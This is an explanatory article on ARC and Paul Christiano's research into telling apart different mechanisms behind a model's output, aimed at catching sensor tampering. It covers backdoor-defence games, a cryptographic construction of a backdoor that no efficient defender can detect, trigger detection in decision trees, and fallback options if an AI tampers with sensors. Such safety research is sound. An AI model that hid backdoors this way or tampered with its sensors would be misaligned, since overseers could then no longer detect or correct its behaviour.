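It is less clear that primes and Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test for different reasons. Both meet the same two conditions on their factors, so one explanation could cover both. Christiano has considered whether this makes the example misleading, but gives an argument for treating the reasons as different. He knows of no way to explain how often the test passes without first estimating how common primes are. The conditions on the factors explain which numbers pass, but not why so many do.

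### The conjecture that different reasons can always be distinguished

ARC hoped that whenever a computation can produce the same output by two clearly different mechanisms, some efficient procedure can identify which one produced it. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that a formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

The claim is somewhat plausible, because it would be odd for a hidden fact to affect what a computation does and yet leave no detectable trace. Christiano had no counterexample. The Fermat test comes closest, but good tests for primes exist.

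But a claim about every possible circuit would have consequences for number theory, physical simulations and neural networks, and Christiano had never seen a similar claim. The lack of a counterexample is also weak evidence while nobody has defined "clearly different mechanisms". Without a definition, defenders of the conjecture can always say that the two mechanisms in an apparent counterexample are really one.

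In *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Benton pointed out in response to Christiano that the conjecture could mean either that a fast discriminator exists or that there is an efficient way to construct one from the model. Primes satisfy the first, weaker claim, because Rabin–Miller is a fast discriminator. But nobody knows a general method that would take the Fermat test as input and produce Rabin–Miller.

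A scrambled circuit illustrates the difference between a fast discriminator existing and anyone being able to find it. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 if either of two checks, A and B, succeeds. In the plain circuit, we can see which check succeeded. Someone then uses a secret key to scramble the circuit so that it behaves identically but nobody can recognise the two checks. A fast discriminator still exists, because a program that contains the key can unscramble the circuit and see which check succeeded. But finding that program from the scrambled circuit alone may be infeasible.

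For this reason, Christiano doesn't expect the stronger claim to hold literally. His modified version allows a hint, provided the hint is roughly no harder to learn than the model. If training can find a scrambled circuit, it should also be able to find the key. For the Fermat test, the hint might indicate which parts of the calculation to randomize. Christiano thinks something like this might produce the AKS test. A general method that did so would have to recover a discovery about numbers without using any facts about numbers, which he calls "a tall order".

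The worst case for an anomaly detector is that no fast discriminator exists. No attribution profile could then separate the two mechanisms, because calculating the profile and applying a quick rule to it would itself be a fast discriminator. ARC's explanation-based test would fail for the same reason. Training the model to report tampering honestly would also fail, because no feasible network could tell the mechanisms apart. If a discriminator exists but is hard to find, these methods could still work with enough help.

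### When a defender can recognise a trigger

The conjecture has no formal statement to prove or refute, but a related problem about backdoors does. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it as a game between an attacker and a defender. It concerns functions that answer 0 or 1, all from some class *F*, such as decision trees of a certain size. The game has four steps:

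1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function *f* from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

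In this game, the defender can read the full description of the function and must decide only whether the current input activates a backdoor, not whether the model contains one. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient defender can find it by examining the model without a particular input.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one normal. The defender would then have no basis for telling which is the normal one.

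If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. The greatest confidence with which a defender can win is

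$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/VC(*F*).

To check whether an input triggers the backdoor, the defender learns a new function from the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, then compares the two functions' outputs on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes at most one output in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including a changed output, so most of the new functions are learned only from normal behaviour. With enough repetitions, the defender's total error is provably at most about 0.15%.

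The learning method in this proof can take exponentially long, but if the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead and win efficiently, provided *ε* is small enough. However, Christiano and colleagues also construct a class of random functions that is easy to defend but hard to learn. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function that passes as normal. The proof for this class assumes that programs can consult a shared source of random answers, known as a random oracle.

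### A backdoor that no efficient defender can recognise

For general circuits of reasonable (polynomial) size, an efficient defender can do barely better than guessing. This theorem assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with identical behaviour.

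The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key, and scrambles the circuit that computes it. To add the backdoor, the attacker removes from the key the information needed to compute the answer at the trigger, writes the opposite answer into the circuit, and scrambles the result. The original and backdoored circuits give different answers on only one input. Even given that input and the whole circuit, an efficient defender can't tell whether the answer came from the original function or from the attacker.

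The theorem rules out a single efficient method that works on every circuit without help such as the trigger or the original key. A program given the trigger could check for it, and a defender with the original key could recompute the correct answer and compare, so this is not an example of two mechanisms that no fast test can tell apart.

It also concerns a circuit that an attacker designed to be unreadable, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. Christiano and colleagues think that trained networks could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to interpret them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) studies backdoors that attackers install through training data, but its main theorem covers only efficiently learnable classes of functions.

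### Reading the mechanism of a decision tree

Looking at the mechanism works for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the tests and flag the input if there were too many.

To see why, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after *d* questions in the normal tree and after *d*\* questions in the backdoored one. Any input that gives the same answers to all of those questions also reaches the same two leaves, so the two trees disagree on it. At least a share 2^−(*d* + *d*\*) of inputs do this, and the attacker may change at most a share *ε*:

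$$2^{-(d+d^*)} \le \varepsilon$$

If *ε* is 2⁻⁴⁰, then *d* and *d*\* add up to at least 40, so one of them must be at least 20. In a normal tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 or more with a probability of at most one in a million, so it has at most a 0.1% chance of getting that deep. The deep leaf is therefore almost always in the backdoored tree, and a limit of 20 questions catches it with few false alarms.

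This defence takes no longer than running the tree once, and it never tries any other input. But the same idea can fail on logical formulas, as an example by Thomas Read shows. The normal formula outputs 1 when the last two of its *n* inputs are on. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 when the first *n* − 1 inputs are on and the last is off. For four inputs, it can be written as

$$f^* = \big((x_1 \lor x_4x_2)\,x_2 \lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3$$

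where ∨ means "or" and writing two terms side by side means "and". Multiplying out the brackets gives *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ ∨ *x*₃*x*₄, so the backdoor is the term *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

A defender might look for a backdoor by checking each gate separately for an unusual pair of inputs. In the nested formula and its longer versions, every gate receives each possible pair at least an eighth of the time, so no pair looks unusual when the trigger arrives. In the multiplied-out form of a 30-input version, the part that detects the trigger is on for only about one random input in 537 million. The two forms always give the same output, but this check reveals the backdoor only in the multiplied-out form.

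Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula first, but have no general method for doing so. They also leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with only a few layers of gates relative to their size.

They chose this game as a model of an AI that behaves well in training and badly later. The comparison is weakest where the game picks the trigger at random, because such an AI would choose when to misbehave. Learning a fresh copy of the model is also a doubtful defence, because the process that produced the deceptive model could produce another. The defence for decision trees does not depend on learning, which is one reason they want more defences that examine a model's mechanism.

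### What later work adds

No proof or accepted counterexample seems to have settled the distinguishability conjecture since 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) formalizes the related idea that if a circuit does something that would be an outrageous coincidence for a random circuit, there is a short explanation that an efficient program can check.

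The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that, in a circuit with 3*n* bits, no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an output that also does. One would expect about a thousand cases, so a circuit with none probably has a structure that prevents them. The conjecture is that some checker accepts a suitable explanation for every circuit with this property and rejects every explanation for about 99% or more of random circuits.

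*amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with an additional assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle whether different reasons can be told apart, because it would show only that a circuit's surprising behaviour has a checkable explanation, not that anyone can efficiently work out which part of the explanation applies to a given input.

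The Alignment Research Center accepts that analysing finished weights could be hopeless in the worst case, and currently plans to deal with obfuscation by recording each new structure as training adds it. This would be like watching the attacker choose the secret key. It might help to find a discriminator if one exists, but it can't help if none is possible.

### If some reasons can't be told apart

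One of the three fallback options Christiano describes is to make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the task properly is easier than tampering. People could install many different sensors, use other AI systems to look for weaknesses, and reject any plan whose results look even slightly suspicious. But a sensor reading eventually becomes data on a computer, and an AI that took over the computer could change it. Christiano also finds it frightening to rely on physical defences against highly capable AIs that would all tamper if they could.

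A less demanding option is to set up the sensors so that they can't be tampered with by accident. Random actions wouldn't fool them, so any part of the AI that proposed a plan that did would have to be aiming to tamper. That aim might be detectable in the part that proposes plans, even if the part that predicts their results can't distinguish tampering from success. But the proposer might also find plans that work without distinguishing why they work. The prime number example doesn't translate easily to this case, so Christiano leaves open whether this approach has the same problem.

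The remaining option is to rely on the AI understanding its situation. Being prime may be unusual because it has so little internal structure, whereas a model that predicts a robbery might represent the people, the cameras and the steps that connect them. If researchers could define what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, they could design detectors for that case and check that the AI understands enough for them to work. They might do this by monitoring how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about what is happening in the world and treating a sudden increase in difficulty as a warning.
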